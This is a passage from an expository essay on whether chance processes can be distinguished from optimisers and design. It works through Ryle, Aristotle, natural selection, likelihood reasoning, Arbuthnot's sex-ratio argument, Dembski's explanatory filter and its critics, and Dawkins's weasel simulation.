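# Chance and intelligence: whether blind processes and optimisers can be told apart by their outcomes

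## What counts as chance and what counts as intelligence

People tend to explain a good result as either luck or cleverness. Philosophers have argued about the line between the two since antiquity, and biologists, economists and computer scientists now face the same problem because some processes fit neither label. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without planning, and search procedures in computing find good designs by trying a great many and keeping the better ones. The question is how far results alone can show whether they came from a blind process that produced something good by luck or from an optimiser, which is roughly a process that reliably does better than luck would.

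In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) asks how we can tell whether a soldier who scores a bull's-eye was lucky or skilled. Almost any single performance could be an accident, so settling the question takes more evidence than the one shot. A skilled soldier will hit the bull or come near it again even if the wind strengthens, the range alters and the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, the next few will probably get closer. He checks his breathing before he pulls the trigger, and he can tell his neighbour what allowance to make for the wind. His past record and his excuses are also evidence. Ryle thinks no single item on this list is decisive, but a modest collection of them usually puts the matter beyond reasonable doubt.

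His companion case is a drunkard at a chessboard who makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute the move to luck if most of his other moves are illegal or irrelevant to the position, if he would be unlikely to repeat it in the same situation, and if he could not explain it or even describe the threat to his own king. Much of this concerns what he would do in circumstances that have not arisen, and one outcome is weak evidence about that.

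### Three senses of chance

"Luck" in these stories covers several different things. In one sense, an event happens by chance if the physical set-up gave it a certain probability, regardless of what anyone knew. *Chance versus Randomness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats this kind of chance as a property of the process, not of the outcome. Suppose someone tosses a coin exactly once and it lands tails. It still had a one-half chance of landing heads, and features of the heads result cannot have fixed that chance, because there was no heads result. Conversely, a coin lying heads up looks the same whether someone tossed it or put it down that way.

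A chance process can also produce a tidy result. The Stanford philosopher Thomas Icard describes a mathematical theory in which an object is random to the extent that it has no short description, and a chance process may well produce an object that is not random. A fair coin tossed twenty times will land heads every time in about one run in a million, and "twenty heads" is a very short description. Skilled results can have probabilities too. An expert who hits the bullseye half the time hits it by chance in the first sense, with a probability of one half.

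Coincidence is a different kind of chance, and the classic treatment of it is in Aristotle's *Physics, Book II*. His example is a man collecting subscriptions for a feast who goes somewhere on other business (to the market, say), meets a man who owes him, and comes home with the money. Had he known the other man would be there, he would have gone for that purpose. Aristotle reports that some people denied that chance was involved in such a case, because the man's wish to go shopping was a definite cause of the meeting. He accepts that it was, but replies that the man could have gone for any number of other reasons, such as to follow somebody, avoid somebody or see a show, and that none of them has anything to do with the money. In his terms, chance is an incidental cause, just as a flute-player is incidentally the cause of a house if the builder happens to play the flute.

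Aristotle requires that the result be of a kind someone might have aimed at, that nobody did aim at it, and that it not happen always or for the most part. If the man normally went to that place to collect payments, he did not get his money by chance. None of this requires a probability. The meeting may have been inevitable, given where each man was walking, and it would still be a coincidence. Aristotle keeps the word "chance" for beings that can deliberate and uses "spontaneity" for the rest, such as a horse that happened to save itself by wandering off, or a tripod that fell and landed on its feet, ready to sit on.

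The third sense matters most for biology and computer search. A trial is blind if the probability of making it does not depend on whether it would help. The standard example is genetic mutation. In *Darwin's Greatest Discovery*, Ayala (2007) separates three things biologists may mean when they call mutations random: that they are rare exceptions to the accurate copying of DNA, that nobody can know which gene will mutate in a given cell, and that they occur independently of whether they benefit or harm the organism. Ayala considers the last meaning the one that matters for evolution.

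It is also the least demanding. Wilkins (1996), in *Evolution and Chance*, suggests asking of every claim of randomness, "random relative to what?" Mutations have ordinary chemical causes. Some happen far more often than others, and existing genes limit what any one mutation can do. So rolls of a loaded die can be as blind as rolls of a fair one, provided that the loading does not favour useful results. Whether mutations are blind in this sense is an empirical question, which biologists tested with bacteria in the 1940s.

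### Search, selection and optimisers

Whether a trial helps depends on what one wants from it. Suppose a household wants better bread but has no idea how baking works. Everyone at the table marks each loaf out of ten, and the average mark is the objective, the score by which outcomes count as better or worse. If dice set the flour, water, yeast and baking time, each loaf is a blind trial. Most such loaves would be bad, some edible, and very few good. This spread of marks is the baseline, the distribution of outcomes to expect if nothing favoured the objective.

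Search means trying options and testing each against the objective until one is good enough. The amount of search can be measured by the number of loaves baked, or by the flour and hours they take. The simplest search is guess and check, where the household rolls the dice for a new recipe each time and stops at the first loaf that scores eight. If one in 200 recipes chosen by dice would score an eight, this takes 200 loaves on average.

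Selection begins when the household keeps some recipes and drops others according to their marks. It becomes cumulative if the household then uses the dice to make a small change to the recipe it kept, bakes again, and keeps the better of the two, so that each round starts from the recipe kept in the last. This may produce a loaf marked eight in far fewer than 200 loaves, but only if recipes close to a decent one tend to be decent themselves. If every loaf except the perfect one were equally inedible, the household would have no basis for choosing between recipes and would be back to guessing.

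Neither dice nor the rule "keep the one with the higher mark" involves foresight, which means choosing a step because of a represented future result. A baker who adds water because she expects a more open crumb has foresight about bread.

An optimiser, in the broad sense, is any process that reliably yields outcomes ranked higher than the baseline's. The baker qualifies, and so does the household with its dice and its rule. A household that bakes once and gets a nine does not, because one nine does not make a process reliable. Guess and check is an odd case because each loaf comes straight from the baseline, yet the last is always an eight or better. An observer who sees only the last loaf, and not the failures before it, will badly misjudge how it came about.

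The broad definition includes very simple objects. Wilkins borrows the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a child's toy that contains balls of three sizes and has two internal layers, the lower with smaller holes than the upper. Haphazard shaking reliably moves the smallest balls to the bottom. If small size is the objective, the toy is an optimiser, which is one reason some writers prefer a narrower definition.

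### Selection without foresight

Aristotle rejected a version of the idea that sorting could explain what seems to require purpose. He describes it with the earlier philosopher Empedocles in mind. On this account, front teeth come up sharp and molars broad by coincidence. Creatures whose parts happened to fit together survived, and the others, like Empedocles' "man-faced ox-progeny", perished. Aristotle replies that teeth come up this way always or nearly always, and that coincidences are not so regular. He holds that things are either the result of coincidence or for an end, and concludes that teeth must be for an end.

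The observation about regularity is a good one, and it does defeat the idea that each child's teeth fall into place by a fresh accident. The weak point is the two-way choice. Inheritance can repeat what sorting has kept. A child's molars come up broad because its ancestors' molars did, and those ancestors ate well enough to have children. (In fairness to Aristotle, the story he was answering has survivors but no account of how they passed on their good luck, and he complains himself that seed would have had to come first.)

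Figures from Ayala show how far selection can depart from chance. Suppose one bacterium in a million carries a mutation that protects it against a given antibiotic. The probability that a bacterium carries three such mutations, each against a different drug, is then one in a million million million. A patient with a trillion bacteria would have about one chance in a million of harbouring a bacterium with all three, which is why doctors treat some infections with several drugs at once.

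With the same figures, the result is very different if the patient takes the drugs one after another. The first drug leaves about a million survivors out of the trillion. If these multiply back to a trillion, about a million of them will resist the second drug too. After another regrowth, about a million will also resist the third. This calculation is crude, since it assumes that the bacteria regrow fully each time and that the patient survives. The mutations are as blind as before, but the patient ends up full of bacteria that resist all three drugs, because a combination that was extremely improbable in one step becomes close to certain in three. Ayala therefore calls selection a creative process. He dismisses arguments from the improbability of random mutation as irrelevant, since mutation alone does not govern evolution.

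Yet natural selection has no foresight. An engineer starts with an idea of what the design should achieve, but the later need to resist a third drug played no part in which bacteria survived the first. Ayala links this lack of foresight to extinction, which has taken perhaps more than 99% of all species that ever lived. The extinction record is only suggestive, because a planner with limited powers might also lose most of what it made. The mechanism of selection is stronger evidence, because it consists of differences in survival and reproduction under present conditions and no representation of the future can enter into it.

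### What Ryle meant by intelligence

Ryle would almost certainly not have called cumulative selection intelligent. He notes that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we keep the word "intelligent" for the people responsible for them. "To be intelligent," he writes, "is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them." Someone applies criteria if he is ready to detect and correct his lapses, to improve on his successes and to learn from the example of others. Ryle also contrasts habit, where each performance is a replica of the last, with intelligent practice, where earlier performances modify later ones. Cumulative selection doesn't fit neatly into either category, because later trials depend on how earlier ones turned out, but nobody in the process is trying to get anything right.

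Ryle, however, does not think intelligence requires foresight. He argues that an act can be intelligent without an inner act of planning to steer it. Planning can itself be clever or stupid, so if every clever act needed clever planning first, that planning would need earlier clever planning, and nobody could ever begin. A witty person can make good jokes without being able to explain how. A marksman can likewise shoot well without first planning the shot, so evidence of his skill is not enough to show that he represented the result and chose his movements because of it.

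A clown's tumble and a clumsy man's may look exactly alike, but the clown trips on purpose, after much rehearsal, where the children can see him, and so as not to hurt himself. Ryle argues that the difference is the clown's skill, not a second, hidden performance inside his head. A skill is a disposition, and a camera cannot record a disposition separately from the tumble. Ryle adds that the inquiry is not into causes. That last claim is harder to accept when the subject is natural selection or a computer program, where people can often look inside and what they find bears directly on how the thing will behave next.

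### Three kinds of evidence

Outcomes are usually the easiest evidence to get. On the rifle range, they are the soldier's other shots and his record. Repeated outcomes are good evidence against chance, as Aristotle saw. Ayala reports that in one group of fishes, *Poeciliopsis*, the placenta evolved independently three times, in each case in under 750,000 years. It is hard to believe that something so complex arose by fluke three times. But repetition shows only that something favours the result, not whether it is a planner or blind selection.

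Evidence about mechanism comes from watching how the result arises, for example whether someone tossed the coin or placed it, whether the soldier steadies his breathing, or whether the rifle is bolted to a bench. This is the most direct evidence about foresight, but it is often the hardest to get. A partial view can also mislead, because someone who sees only the shaking of Sober's toy would expect the balls to end up in random positions.

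The remaining kind comes from changing the conditions and observing the result. A rifle bolted to a bench and aimed at the bullseye will outshoot any marksman until somebody moves the target a foot to the left. Natural selection does adapt populations to new conditions, but only after the change, through deaths over generations. More than 200 species of insects and rodents developed resistance to pesticides such as DDT that their ancestors had never encountered. By Ayala's account, they did so because a few individuals already carried a helpful mutation when the spraying began.

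Preparing for a change before it comes is sometimes a sign of foresight, but natural selection can produce the same behaviour. Trees can evolve to drop their leaves before the first frost after many generations of past winters, without any representation of the next one. A better test of foresight is whether something prepares for a change that has no precedent.

### Weighing luck against skill

The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose a beginner hits the bull once in 50 shots and an expert once in 2. A single hit then favours the expert by 1/2 ÷ 1/50, or 25 to 1. If the shots are independent, the ratios multiply, so three hits in three shots favour the expert by 25 × 25 × 25, or 15,625 to 1.

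Misses count as well. A beginner misses 98% of the time and an expert 50%, so each miss favours the beginner by 1.96 to 1. One hit in ten shots therefore favours the beginner by about 17 to 1. Reporting only the hit, without the nine misses, would make the same shots look like evidence for an expert.

The multiplication also assumes that the shots are independent. If a beginner's crooked sights happen to cancel his own error, his second hit adds little evidence after the first, and 15,625 is far too high. The ratio also compares only the hypotheses that somebody thought of. Three hits in three are nearly six times as likely from a bolted rifle that hits nine times in ten as from the expert.

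Finding the probability that the soldier is an expert takes both a correct likelihood ratio and the prior probability, which is how likely he was to be an expert before he fired. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that he is an expert after he fires are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If half the people on the range are experts, one hit raises the probability from 50% to about 96%. If only one in a thousand is, one hit raises it to only about 2.4%, because most hits come from beginners. If a thousand people fire one shot each, the 999 beginners will score about 20 hits between them, while the one expert will score half a hit on average. With the same prior, three hits in three would raise the probability to about 94%, but if only one person in a million were an expert, they would raise it to only about 1.5%.

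Somebody could count the experts on a rifle range, but nobody has a comparable count for larger questions, such as whether an eye or a universe was designed. Two people who agree about every likelihood can therefore still reach opposite conclusions if their prior probabilities differ.

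## London birth records and the inference from improbability to design

In 1710 John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, used public records to argue that God regulates human births. The records gave the number of boys and girls christened in London each year from 1629 to 1710. More boys than girls were christened in all 82 years, with the difference ranging from 82 in 1703 (7,765 boys and 7,683 girls) to 800 in 1698.

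Arbuthnot, in *An Argument for Divine Providence*, treats each birth as the throw of a die with two equally likely sides, M and F. He shows that an exact tie is rare when there are many dice. Ten dice split evenly in 252 of 1,024 cases, or about one in four, and the fraction falls as the number of dice grows. The probability that boys outnumber girls in a given year is therefore just under one half. He rounds it up to one half, which slightly favours chance, and multiplies to get the probability of 82 such years in a row, which is (1/2)^82, or about 2 in 10^25.

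Arbuthnot thought even this was too generous to chance, because the excess of boys also stayed within narrow limits and he expected the same pattern in other cities and ages. He did not calculate how much difference this made. He concluded that "it is Art, not Chance, that governs", and suggested that the surplus of boys is meant to make up for the greater number of men who die because they must seek their food in danger, leaving roughly one man for each woman at the age of marriage.

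Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, distinguishes two arguments that Arbuthnot might have been making. The first is that we should reject chance because the records would be so improbable if chance had produced them. This form of argument is invalid, because every possible sequence of a million fair coin tosses has a probability of (1/2)^1,000,000, and getting one of them is no reason to conclude that the coin is unfair. In the second, Arbuthnot compares chance with design by their likelihood ratio. Sober leans towards the second reading because Arbuthnot says what a benevolent God would want.

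For the argument to work, Arbuthnot also needs a reason to think the records were probable if God arranged the births, and he offers little. Sober asks how Arbuthnot knows that God wants equal numbers of men and women at the age of marriage, and why God would achieve this by having more boys born instead of letting fewer boys die.

### Bernoulli's die and De Moivre's reply

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli objected that Arbuthnot had tested only one chance hypothesis. In letters published in 1713, he proposed that each birth yields a boy with probability 18/35, as if decided by a die with 18 male faces and 17 female ones. He calculated that in a year with 14,000 births, the proportion of boys would fall within the range of Arbuthnot's table with probability 300/301. Such a die would produce roughly the narrow limits that had impressed Arbuthnot.

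Arbuthnot's main number, the probability of more boys than girls in all 82 years, changes even more. If births are independent and the yearly totals are those in his table, Bernoulli's die gives this result with a probability of somewhat over three in four. The result is about 4 × 10^24 times as probable with the die as with a fair coin. Arbuthnot was right to reject the fair coin, but the die is an equally blind process.

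Bernoulli's die does not fit the records perfectly either. In 1661, 53.6% of the christened children were boys, and with that many christenings a year, the die would produce a figure that high only about once in 50,000 years. Sober reports that the statistician F. J. Anscombe found too much variation from year to year to fit any fixed probability. The historian of statistics Anders Hald noticed that the most extreme years were 1659 to 1661, around the restoration of the monarchy, and that christenings had fallen from about 10,000 a year before 1642 to about 6,000 in the 1650s. Politics may have affected which children the records included. *Arbuthnot and the Human Sex Ratio* suggests disease instead, since epidemics were common and may affect deaths before birth differently from deaths of adults. This remains a conjecture, because the number of births accounts for only about a fifth of the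 excess variation.

Abraham De Moivre, a French-born mathematician who worked in London, defended Arbuthnot in *The Doctrine of Chances*. He accepted Bernoulli's comparison with a die but asked where the die came from. If someone showed us dice that each had 18 white faces and 17 black ones, we would not doubt that a craftsman had made them that way for a purpose. De Moivre thought the ratio of boys to girls, which is stable and helps to propagate the species, was also the result of design.

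Sober points out that this argument is new rather than a restatement of Arbuthnot's. Bernoulli had described the mechanism that determines each child's sex, while De Moivre wanted to know why the mechanism is set as it is. The two explanations are compatible, and De Moivre came to accept a compromise in which the birth records result from rolls of a die that God designed.

However, De Moivre did not estimate how probable a setting of 18/35 would be if nobody had designed it, and it is hard to see how he could have. People know that craftsmen make dice and that stones do not break into 35 equal faces by themselves, but nobody had comparable experience of how reproductive systems come about. He relied instead on a general principle that matter cannot give itself laws, so any laws it follows must come from outside.

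### The sex ratio without a planner

Natural selection offers an answer to De Moivre's question, one he had not considered. Darwin sketched a version of it in 1871, assuming that animals pair monogamously, but withdrew it three years later and left the problem to the future. In 1884 Carl Düsing gave a mathematical version that does not require monogamy.

Suppose a generation contains 600 men and 400 women who together have 1,200 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the average man has two children and the average woman has three. Parents who had mostly daughters therefore end up with more grandchildren, and if their children inherit the tendency to have daughters, it spreads. As it spreads, women become less scarce and the advantage shrinks until it disappears when the numbers are equal. Polygamy does not change this, because a few men with twenty children each and many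 with none can still average two.

The British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher argued in 1930 that selection favours giving equal total resources to sons and daughters, rather than producing equal numbers of them. These resources include everything parents give a child until it is independent. If there are *m* sons and *f* daughters, and each son receives *c*ₘ on average and each daughter *c*𝒻, the population settles where *m* × *c*ₘ = *f* × *c*𝒻. If one side of this equation is smaller, the same resources produce more grandchildren when given to that sex, so selection favours parents who give it more.

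For example, suppose parents invest 20 units in a child who reaches independence and 5 in one who dies early. Every girl survives, but one boy in five dies. The average investment is then 17 units per newborn boy and 20 per newborn girl, so total investment in each sex is equal when 20 boys are born for every 17 girls. Sixteen of those boys and all 17 girls reach independence, so the male excess exists at birth but is gone by the end of parental care. Sober says instead that heavier male mortality during care predicts an excess of males at the end of it. Bernoulli's ratio of 18 to 17 would require parents to invest about 6% less in the average newborn boy than in the average girl.

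Fisher's account of the sex ratio doesn't require boys and girls to be equally likely at birth, or anyone to have planned the ratio. The sex of each child is still a matter of chance, but differences in the number of grandchildren determine how selection shifts the odds. No parent has to know the ratio or want to change it.

A single ratio is weak evidence for this account, because somebody could adjust the estimates of how much parents invest in each son or daughter until the theory fit. Stronger evidence comes from species in which the theory predicts a different ratio. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton considered parasitic wasps whose young mate with one another on the host where they hatched, before the fertilised daughters fly away. If only one mother has laid eggs there, her sons compete only with each other, and she does best to produce just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.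 As more mothers share a host, Hamilton's predicted ratio approaches Fisher's.

Many insects have many more females than males. Sober thinks the design hypothesis fails here because it makes no prediction. Its defenders can say that God was kind in making the sexes nearly equal in humans and very unequal in wasps, but they have no independent account of what kindness to a wasp would involve.

### Dembski's explanatory filter

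William Dembski, an American mathematician and philosopher, is a leading figure in the intelligent design movement, which holds that an intelligent cause produced some features of living things. In *The Design Inference* (1998) he set out a general procedure for recognising design, which he calls the explanatory filter. The second edition (2023), written with the software engineer Winston Ewert, keeps the same sequence of eliminations.

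An investigator using the filter considers regularity, chance and design, in that order. If the event was highly probable, the investigator attributes it to a regularity and stops. Otherwise the investigator considers chance, and rejects it only if the event was sufficiently improbable and also "specified", meaning that it matches a pattern given independently of the event. If the investigator rejects chance, the event counts as design.

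Dembski explains specification with an archer. An arrow in a small target is impressive if the target was there beforehand, but not if the archer painted it around the arrow. Statisticians usually guard against the second case by fixing the pattern before they collect the data. Dembski considers this too strict, because a codebreaker may find the key to a message only after intercepting it and can still be sure that the message is not random noise. He therefore allows patterns found afterwards if the investigator could have drawn them from background knowledge that does not alter the event's probability under the chance hypothesis. Dembski says that an event that is improbable and specified has "specified complexity". Complexity here means improbability, which he sometimes measures in bits, as −log₂ of the probability.

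Dembski's favourite everyday example is Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey who drew lots to decide which party would come first on the ballot. The Democrats came first 40 times out of 41. With fair draws, the probability of at least 40 is 42/2^41, or about 1 in 50 billion. Dembski rules out regularity because Caputo is unlikely to have innocently used a biased device, rejects chance because the probability is so small, and concludes that Caputo arranged the result.

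How small a probability must be to rule out chance depends on how many opportunities the event had to occur. Someone wins almost every lottery, so one winner's luck is no reason to suspect fraud. For his strictest threshold, Dembski multiplies 10^80 particles in the universe by 10^25 seconds and by 10^45 changes of state per second, which gives 10^150 as a limit on the number of specified events that could ever occur. He rejects chance for any specified event with a probability below half of 10^−150. Arbuthnot's records fall far short of this threshold, which would require boys to outnumber girls for about 500 years in a row. Caputo would have needed about 500 straight draws for the Democrats, so Dembski's verdict on him relies on a less strict threshold.

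Dembski later changed the formula. He multiplies the probability of the pattern by 10^120, an estimate of how many elementary operations the universe could have performed, and by the number of patterns that are at least as easy to describe. If the product is below one half, he infers design. His main biological example is the flagellum, the rotating tail with which some bacteria swim. He allows for 10^20 patterns as simple as "bidirectional rotary motor-driven propeller", so the probability of a flagellum without design would have to be below half of 10^−140. He says nobody has yet calculated that probability exactly. The methods he proposes assume that the parts came together at random, which is not how biologists think flagella evolved.

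*How Not to Detect Design* (Fitelson, Stephens and Sober, 1999) identifies problems at every step. Under the filter, an event counts as regular only if it is of a common type, but well-established laws often explain rare events, such as the return of a comet. An investigator can also satisfy part of the test for specification by writing down every possible outcome, since one of them is bound to fit. The bound rests on the number of events that anyone could ever specify, but that number does not limit the probabilities that a good theory may assign to them. A well-confirmed theory can imply that an event that did happen was less probable than 1 in 10^150.

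Their objection to the treatment of chance resembles Bernoulli's. The filter is supposed to eliminate every relevant chance hypothesis, but investigators can eliminate only those they have thought of. If Arbuthnot had run his records through it with the fair coin as his only chance hypothesis and a threshold suited to 82 years, he would have concluded that God was responsible, because he had not considered the die with 18 male faces, a chance hypothesis that was also available to him.

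### Can elimination alone establish design?

A more basic difficulty is that applying the filter involves estimating how probable the outcome is if chance produced it, but not how probable it is if a designer did. Fitelson and colleagues illustrate this with an urn in which either 10% or 1% of the balls are green. Somebody draws ten balls and seven are green. If the urn is large, the probability of this is about 9 in a million in the first case and about 1 in a million million in the second. One of the two hypotheses is true, but a rule that rejected any hypothesis that made the result very improbable would reject both. Comparing the two probabilities favours the 10% hypothesis by more than seven million to one.

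Dembski replied in *Another Way to Detect Design?*, published by Metanexus. He sees no reason why rejecting a hypothesis should require a rival. We can reject the idea that the moon is made of cheese without having a better theory of its composition. He also gives an example with two urns, one with 50% white balls and the other with 70%. Someone draws a ball a thousand times, putting it back each time, and every ball is white. The probability of this is roughly 1 in 10^300 for the first urn and 1 in 10^155 for the second. Comparing the two probabilities overwhelmingly favours the second urn, but the sensible conclusion is that nobody sampled either urn at random.

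Dembski is right about this example. A likelihood ratio does not show when to look for further hypotheses, and a minute probability is a good reason to look. But the example works because everyone can think of something that would make a thousand white balls likely, such as a person who picked them out or a third urn with no black balls. Of these, only the person might count as a designer. In the example with the green balls, somebody watched the urn being filled and knows that there is no third possibility, so the small probabilities are no reason to reject both hypotheses. Samples and other observations of the moon contradict the theory that it is made of cheese more or less outright, whereas a chance hypothesis usually allows the observed result and only makes it improbable.

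Planetary orbits also show that rejecting chance can leave explanations other than design. The planets travel round the sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, and Newton attributed this to an intelligent agent. The encyclopedia entry *Arbuthnot, John* records that in 1732 Daniel Bernoulli used an argument like Arbuthnot's to show that the small inclinations of the orbits could not be due to chance. Newton and Bernoulli were right that the orbits were not independent accidents. Astronomers now attribute the pattern to the rotating disc of gas and dust from which the planets formed.

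Something similar happened over a few months in 1967. The astronomer Jocelyn Bell detected radio pulses from space at intervals of 1.337 seconds, and one series lasted half an hour, or about 1,340 pulses. *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"* (Elsberry and Shallit, 2009) argues that Dembski's filter would have classed this signal as designed, because it was regular, easy to describe and extremely improbable as random noise. Bell's team did consider an intelligent source and called the signal LGM-1, for "little green men", but they also asked what such a source would lead them to expect. Further signals turned up from widely separated directions, which made a single intelligent source unlikely, and several independent ones seemed implausible. The pulses turned out to come from spinning neutron stars.

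Dembski also argues against comparing likelihoods on the ground that the relevant event must be identified first. In the Caputo case, he says, that event is the whole class of sequences with at least 40 Democrats, not the exact sequence of 41 draws. He thinks the likelihood approach can identify this class only by borrowing his notion of specification. This seems wrong for Caputo, because the likelihoods can be compared using only the exact sequence. Suppose a cheat would put the Democrats first nine times in ten. The exact sequence then has a probability of 0.9^40 × 0.1, or about 1 in 700, compared with 1 in 2.2 trillion if the draws were fair. The ratio is about three billion to one.

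But an honest clerk with an urn that happened to favour the Democrats nine times in ten would produce the same sequence with the same probability. The draws are strong evidence of a bias, but they cannot show whether Caputo intended it. Bernoulli and De Moivre disagreed over the same issue. Settling it takes other evidence, such as an inspection of the urn or evidence of Caputo's motives. Fitelson and colleagues wrote that the judges found against him, but the second part of the Metanexus essay corrects them. The New Jersey Supreme Court did not conclude that he had cheated, and only suggested changes in how he held the drawings.

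Dembski leaves out the designer's likelihood mainly because designers innovate. He argues that no one can predict what an inventor will do, yet people recognise inventions all the time. Archaeologists identify some objects as tools without knowing what they were for. He adds that most claims about likelihoods in biology are subjective, since nobody can attach a number to "God designed living organisms" or to "natural selection and random mutation" as a general account of evolution.

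The last complaint is fair, but it also applies to his own method. The filter cannot rule out natural selection without an estimate of how probable the outcome would be under natural selection. And if nobody can say what a designer would be likely to do, the outcome cannot count as evidence for one. Suppose an arrangement has a probability of 10^−25 by chance, and a designer would have been equally likely to choose any of 10^30 arrangements, including this one. Its probability under design is then 10^−30, so the evidence favours chance by 100,000 to 1.

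Archaeologists are in a much better position than this. They know how people can work stone and what marks chipping leaves, so they can roughly estimate how probable such marks are if a person made the object, even when they cannot guess its use. Dembski asks how anyone recognised the first toolmakers as acting deliberately. Part of the answer is that people can watch toolmakers at work and see them correct their mistakes, which is the sort of evidence Ryle used for the marksman.

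Elimination can establish design in the special case where the list of explanations is complete and the evidence is logically incompatible with all of them except design. If the evidence only makes the others improbable, the conclusion also depends on how probable the evidence is given design and how probable design was beforehand. In the Caputo case people make assumptions about these probabilities without noticing, because it is obvious what a partisan clerk might want and that he had the means to get it, but nobody has this kind of background knowledge about any designer of a flagellum.

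### Which probability?

Even the probability under chance is hard to determine. Elsberry and Shallit argue that Dembski sometimes calculates it from the process that produced the event, and at other times treats every possible outcome as equally likely, whatever the process was.

One of Dembski's examples is a radio signal based on the film *Contact*, in which 1,000 ones and zeros spell out the prime numbers up to 89. He gives its probability as 1 in 2^1000, or about 10^−301. This assumes that ones and zeros are equally likely, although nearly all the digits in the signal are ones. If the source emits a one 97.7% of the time, the probability rises to about 3 × 10^−48, which is far above his bound of 10^−150. If the source sends 24 primes below 100 picked at random, the probability is about 3 × 10^−34. There is also a problem with the specification, because the string Dembski printed accidentally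 leaves out the prime 59 and so does not fit the pattern that anyone would have named in advance.

If all outcomes count as equally likely, nature produces specified complexity easily. Ice crystals are highly symmetrical, and some fungi grow outwards in circles up to 200 metres across. Elsberry and Shallit also describe a simple program that produces it. The program starts with an empty string and, in each round, adds a new random digit, 0 or 1, to both ends. After *n* rounds the result is a palindrome of length 2*n*. Only one in 2^*n* strings of that length is a palindrome, so 500 rounds are enough to pass Dembski's universal bound. Dembski says no combination of chance and law can produce specified complexity, but this program does so with random digits and one fixed rule.

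The other way of calculating avoids these results. Given the rule, a palindrome was certain, so the string has no specified complexity. Dembski says something like this about ice crystals, which form as they do because of the properties of water. But this calculation requires knowing the process, and the filter was meant for cases where the process is unknown. Until scientists understood how crystals grow, the filter would have classed the tree-like mineral deposits called dendrites as designed. Elsberry and Shallit add that triangular snowflakes, which form under rare conditions, still had no detailed physical explanation, so the filter would attribute them to a designer and ordinary six-sided ones to physics.

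Dembski replies to such examples that natural processes can pass specified complexity on but cannot originate it. An inked block prints a Dürer woodcut mechanically, for instance, but the pattern on the block came from Dürer. He can likewise say that any specified complexity in a program's output came from whoever wrote the program, and that a plant whose leaves follow a mathematical sequence shows that someone designed it.

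This reply protects the theory but makes it very hard to test. When critics raised the natural nuclear reactors at Oklo in Gabon, where uranium deposits sustained a chain reaction long before there were people, Dembski answered that if the reactors met his criterion, at worst they would turn out to be designed. No natural object could then be a counterexample. Dembski also assumes what he needs to show when he appeals to the woodcut. People know independently that Dürer carved the block, whereas the dispute about organisms is over whether their history leads back to a designer at all. Since then, people have used computer simulations and mathematical results known as the no-free-lunch theorems to try to settle whether an evolutionary process can build up specified outcomes through cumulative selection, or can only pass on what a programmer put in.

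### How scientists regard the programme

Scientists and philosophers of science have overwhelmingly rejected the filter and specified complexity as a way of detecting design in nature. An article from the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, lists more than a dozen critiques of Dembski's information arguments from 2001 to 2007. Elsberry worked for that organisation, so he was not neutral, but readers can check his and Shallit's calculations.

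The ideas have found little use outside the intelligent design movement. In 2006 Elsberry and Shallit searched the American Mathematical Society's database of mathematical publications and found no papers that used "specified complexity" or "complex specified information" in Dembski's sense. When Stephen Meyer, another advocate of intelligent design, wrote that information theorists use the term "specified complexity", Shallit asked him which ones, and Meyer could name only Dembski.

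A few years after the first edition, Dembski himself described the reception of his work more favourably. He conceded that philosophers of science were not convinced that specified complexity was even coherent, but said that mathematicians and statisticians had been more generous and that engineers and the defence industry had shown the most interest. He also recommended the filter to people searching for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, some of whom have replied that they do not use it and look for artificially simple signals instead.

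## Simulated evolution of a sentence and of digital organisms

The English clergyman William Paley opened his *Natural Theology* (1802) by comparing a stone with a watch. He might suppose that a stone found on a heath had lain there for ever, but he could not suppose this of a watch, because its parts work together to tell the time and would fail to do so if they had different shapes or a different order. He called this property "relation" and found it throughout living things. For example, a fish's eye has a much rounder lens than a land animal's, which it needs to focus light arriving through water. Paley concluded that organisms had a designer. *Darwin's Greatest Discovery* recounts that Darwin read the book with delight as a student at Cambridge. Darwin continued to accept that organs suit their functions, but he explained this by natural selection, which accumulates small inherited variations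 that help their bearers survive and reproduce.

Nobody can watch an eye evolve, and most of the intermediate forms are extinct. But a computer can record every step of a simulated history, and people have used such simulations to find out how much difference it makes when changes accumulate.

### A sentence from *Hamlet*

The best-known simulation is from *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), by the biologist Richard Dawkins. Its target is Hamlet's remark about a cloud, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. A monkey typing at random with 26 capital letters and a space bar has one chance in 27 of getting each character right, so each attempt at the whole sentence succeeds with probability (1/27)^28. The monkey would need about 1.2 × 10^40 attempts on average. Dawkins estimated that his computer would take about 10^30 years to find the sentence by guessing and checking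 in this way, which he calls single-step selection.

His program also starts with a random string. It copies the string many times with occasional random errors, keeps the copy closest to the target, and uses that copy as the parent of the next generation. By generation 20 of the first run, the string was MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL, and by generation 43 it matched the target. Two further runs took 64 and 41 generations. The first run took about half an hour, but when Dawkins rewrote the program in a faster language, it took 11 seconds.

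The search tests many more strings than there are generations, because each generation contains many copies. Dawkins gives neither the number of copies nor the error rate. With 100 copies per generation, 43 generations would amount to 4,300 strings, which is still a tiny fraction of 10^40.

A simpler procedure shows where the saving comes from. It draws all 28 characters at random, keeps the ones that are right, and redraws the others until all 28 are right. A single position takes 27 draws on average. The whole sentence takes longer because it is complete only when the slowest position is right. The probability that every position is right by round *t* is (1 − (26/27)^*t*)^28, which gives an average of about 105 rounds. About 18 of the 28 characters are already right after 27 rounds, and most of the remaining time is spent on the last few.

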